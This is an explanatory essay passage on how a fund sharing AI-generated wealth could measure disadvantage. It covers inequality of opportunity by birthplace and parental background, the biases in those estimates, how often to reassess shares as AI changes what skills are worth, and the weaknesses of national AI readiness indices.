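Newer kinds of data have helped where records were scarce. Togo had no register of poor households during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it used mobile phone records and satellite images to decide whom to pay. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing by district or occupation would have, but 9% to 35% more than a complete register of households would have. The method can't find people without phones, and people who know that the government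 is watching their phone use may change it.

Rich countries can measure income far better than this because employers report wages to the tax office, but tax records still don't show who could have earned more.

### How much of income depends on where people are born

Country of birth is a good tag because most governments record it, nobody can change it, and it predicts a lot about a person's income. In *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, Milanovic divided the population of each of nearly 120 countries into 100 income groups, using data from around 2008. When he weighted countries by population, country of residence alone accounted for 66% of the variation in income among these groups. He used residence as a proxy for birthplace because fewer than 3% of people live outside the country where they were born.

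Inequality within a country matters as well, especially to its poorest people. Milanovic found that each extra point of inequality, on a Gini scale from 0 to 100, went with an income about 6% lower for the poorest twentieth of a population. By his figures, if one country's Gini is 10 points higher than another's, its average income would have to be about twice as high for its poorest people to be equally well off. Inequality made no difference to the incomes of people about four fifths of the way up the income scale. Anyone designing a fund to reach the poorest people should therefore consider how unequal a nation is as well as how rich it is.

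Differences between countries are also shrinking. Milanovic estimates that their share of global income inequality fell from 81% in 1988 to 55% in 2018, mainly because incomes rose fast in Asia. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues expect differences within countries to account for more than half of global inequality in spending by the mid-2030s. A formula based on national averages would then miss most of the inequality it is meant to correct.

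Researchers measure the effect of other circumstances by replacing each person's income with the average for people in the same circumstances. Suppose two people with poorly educated parents earn €10,000 and €30,000, and two with well-educated parents earn €40,000 and €80,000. The Gini coefficient of these four incomes is 0.34. If everyone had the average for their pair, €20,000 or €60,000, the coefficient would be 0.25. Parents' education therefore predicts about 73% of the inequality.

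Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues (2026), in *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility*, estimated how much of the income inequality within each of 72 countries could be predicted from up to seven circumstances: sex, ethnicity, place of birth, and the education and occupation of each parent. On average, the share was 40.9%. It was 18.9% in Denmark in 2011, 76.7% in South Africa in 2017 and 41.6% in the latest data for the United States.

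Measured inequality of opportunity depends on where researchers draw the boundary. European countries do well in these comparisons, but *Playing the birth lottery in Europe* (Valentini, Brunori and colleagues, 2026) treats 29 of them as one country. Income across the combined population had a Gini coefficient of 0.39 in 2019, of which circumstances at birth predicted 0.23. Country of birth accounted for 64% of that share, far more than parents' occupation (26%) or education (9%). By this measure, opportunities are about as unequal in Europe as in China or India. National funds that each divided their money fairly among their own residents would not address country of birth, the largest cause of this inequality.

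### Why these estimates are usually too low

As in Roemer's procedure, circumstances that a survey leaves out count as effort, which makes the estimates too low. Ferreira and colleagues include no measure of talent or childhood health among their seven circumstances. They also assume that everyone in a household is equally well off, which hides most of the difference between men and women who live together. Other researchers use longer lists of circumstances, but not for every country. The OECD's *Levels and trends in inequality of opportunity*, a study of mostly rich countries, also includes whether people's parents owned their home, but it lacks this information for Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom.

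Estimates can also be too high. If researchers split a small survey into hundreds of groups, some groups will have high average incomes by chance, and the estimate will include these chance differences as effects of circumstances. Ferreira and colleagues limit the problem by splitting a group only when the difference in income is larger than chance would likely produce.

Hufe, Peichl and Weishaar (2021) estimated an upper limit in *Lower and upper bound estimates of inequality of opportunity for emerging economies* by following the same people over several years in twelve countries and counting everything that stayed constant in a person's income as circumstance. This overstates the role of circumstance, because some people are consistently ambitious or idle, but it includes every fixed circumstance that the surveys missed. For household income, the usual estimates were on average only 5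 percentage points from the lower limit but 28.5 points below the upper one. The range is even wider in Europe, where Carranza (2020) studied 24 countries and found lower limits of up to 31% of total inequality and upper limits of up to 90.5%.

A designer can conclude that circumstances matter a great deal, but not exactly how much. These estimates also describe whole populations, so even if the 41% figure for the United States were exact, it would not show how much of any one person's low income was due to bad luck. It can support the case for a larger compensation fund, but it can't be used to decide who should be paid.

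### When AI changes what skills are worth

Even an accurate measure may soon be wrong. Suppose a translator can earn €50,000 a year and a plumber €35,000, and a fund has €20,000 a year to make their incomes as equal as possible. It gives the translator €2,500 and the plumber €17,500, so each has €52,500. Then AI cuts the translator's pay to €20,000, while the plumber, whose customers are now richer, can earn €45,000.

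| Rule | Translator after AI | Plumber after AI | Gap before AI | Gap after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off assessment before AI | €22,500 | €62,500 | €0 | €40,000 |
| Immediate reassessment | €40,000 | €45,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Equal shares | €30,000 | €55,000 | €15,000 | €25,000 |

Without any fund, the gap after AI would be €25,000. Using the old assessment widens it to €40,000, because the fund is still paying the plumber for a disadvantage that no longer exists. Equal shares leave it at €25,000. The same widening could happen between nations if a country that had grown rich from office work for foreign clients lost that business to AI, while a poorer copper exporter gained from the demand for data centres.

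A one-off assessment doesn't discourage work once it is over, because nobody can then get more money by earning less. But people who know it is coming have a strong reason to look poor on the day, especially if it will fix their share for life.

Regular reassessment keeps shares up to date but brings back Mirrlees's problem. Suppose the translator could retrain and earn €35,000. The fund would then give her €15,000 and the plumber €5,000, leaving each with €50,000. She would earn €15,000 more than before but be only €10,000 better off. Reassessment also always involves a delay. If officials reassess every five years and the translator loses her work to AI just after an assessment, she could spend almost five years on the old share.

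One way to reduce both problems would be to reassess occupations instead of people. For example, if translators' average pay fell by more than a fifth, everyone who had recently worked as a translator would get a larger share. No translator could get the larger share just by working less, since one person hardly affects the average. Tax offices also already have the pay figures. The rule would miss people who were still training, and it would overpay translators who had quickly found better work.

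Equal shares avoid these problems, but a fund still has to find everybody, which is hard in some countries. Research published by the Church of Sweden compared the share of intended recipients that various programmes missed. Four universal schemes each missed fewer than 10%, and two of them, Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's payments for children, missed fewer than 2%. South Africa, which uses a simple means test to exclude better-off people, reached over 70% of its children and older people but missed a larger share of its intended recipients than the universal schemes did. Equal shares also give money to people like Kamal, though a tax on high incomes can take much of it back.

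### Could AI readiness measure a nation's starting position?

Several organisations score countries on how prepared they are for AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. A fund for AI wealth might need such a measure, since income reflects how a nation did in the economy before advanced AI.

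The ranking again depends on how the index weights its parts. Suppose one country scores 80 for infrastructure and 40 for skills, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, their averages are 60 and 55, so the second country counts as less prepared and should get more. If skills count twice as much as infrastructure, the averages are about 53 and 57, and the first country should get more. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets users set their own weights, but a fund has to pick one set.

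A less obvious difficulty is that readiness scores have no true zero. An income of zero means no income, but a readiness score of zero is only the lowest point on a scale that somebody chose. Suppose North scores 0.8, Middle 0.55 and South 0.35. Sharing the fund in proportion to each nation's population divided by its readiness score gives South 72%, compared with 87.8% when income at market rates replaces readiness. Adding 1 to every score would leave the ranking and the gaps between nations unchanged, but South's share would drop to 64%. Readiness scores can therefore rank nations, but they provide no basis for giving one nation twice as much as another.

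Some components of these scores are also easy to change. A government can pass a law on AI or publish a strategy in a few months, and it could just as easily delay either if low scores brought in money. Measures of electricity supply or schooling are harder to manipulate.

Finally, a country's readiness score doesn't measure how much it could lose from AI. In 2024, economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 26% in low-income ones, because poorer countries have less office work. A country with few computers may miss most of the gains from AI but also suffer fewer of the early losses, so its score would be a poor guide to how much compensation it should receive. Readiness scores are more useful for deciding what kind of help to offer. A country that scores badly because its electricity keeps failing probably needs a better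 grid before a quota of computing power.
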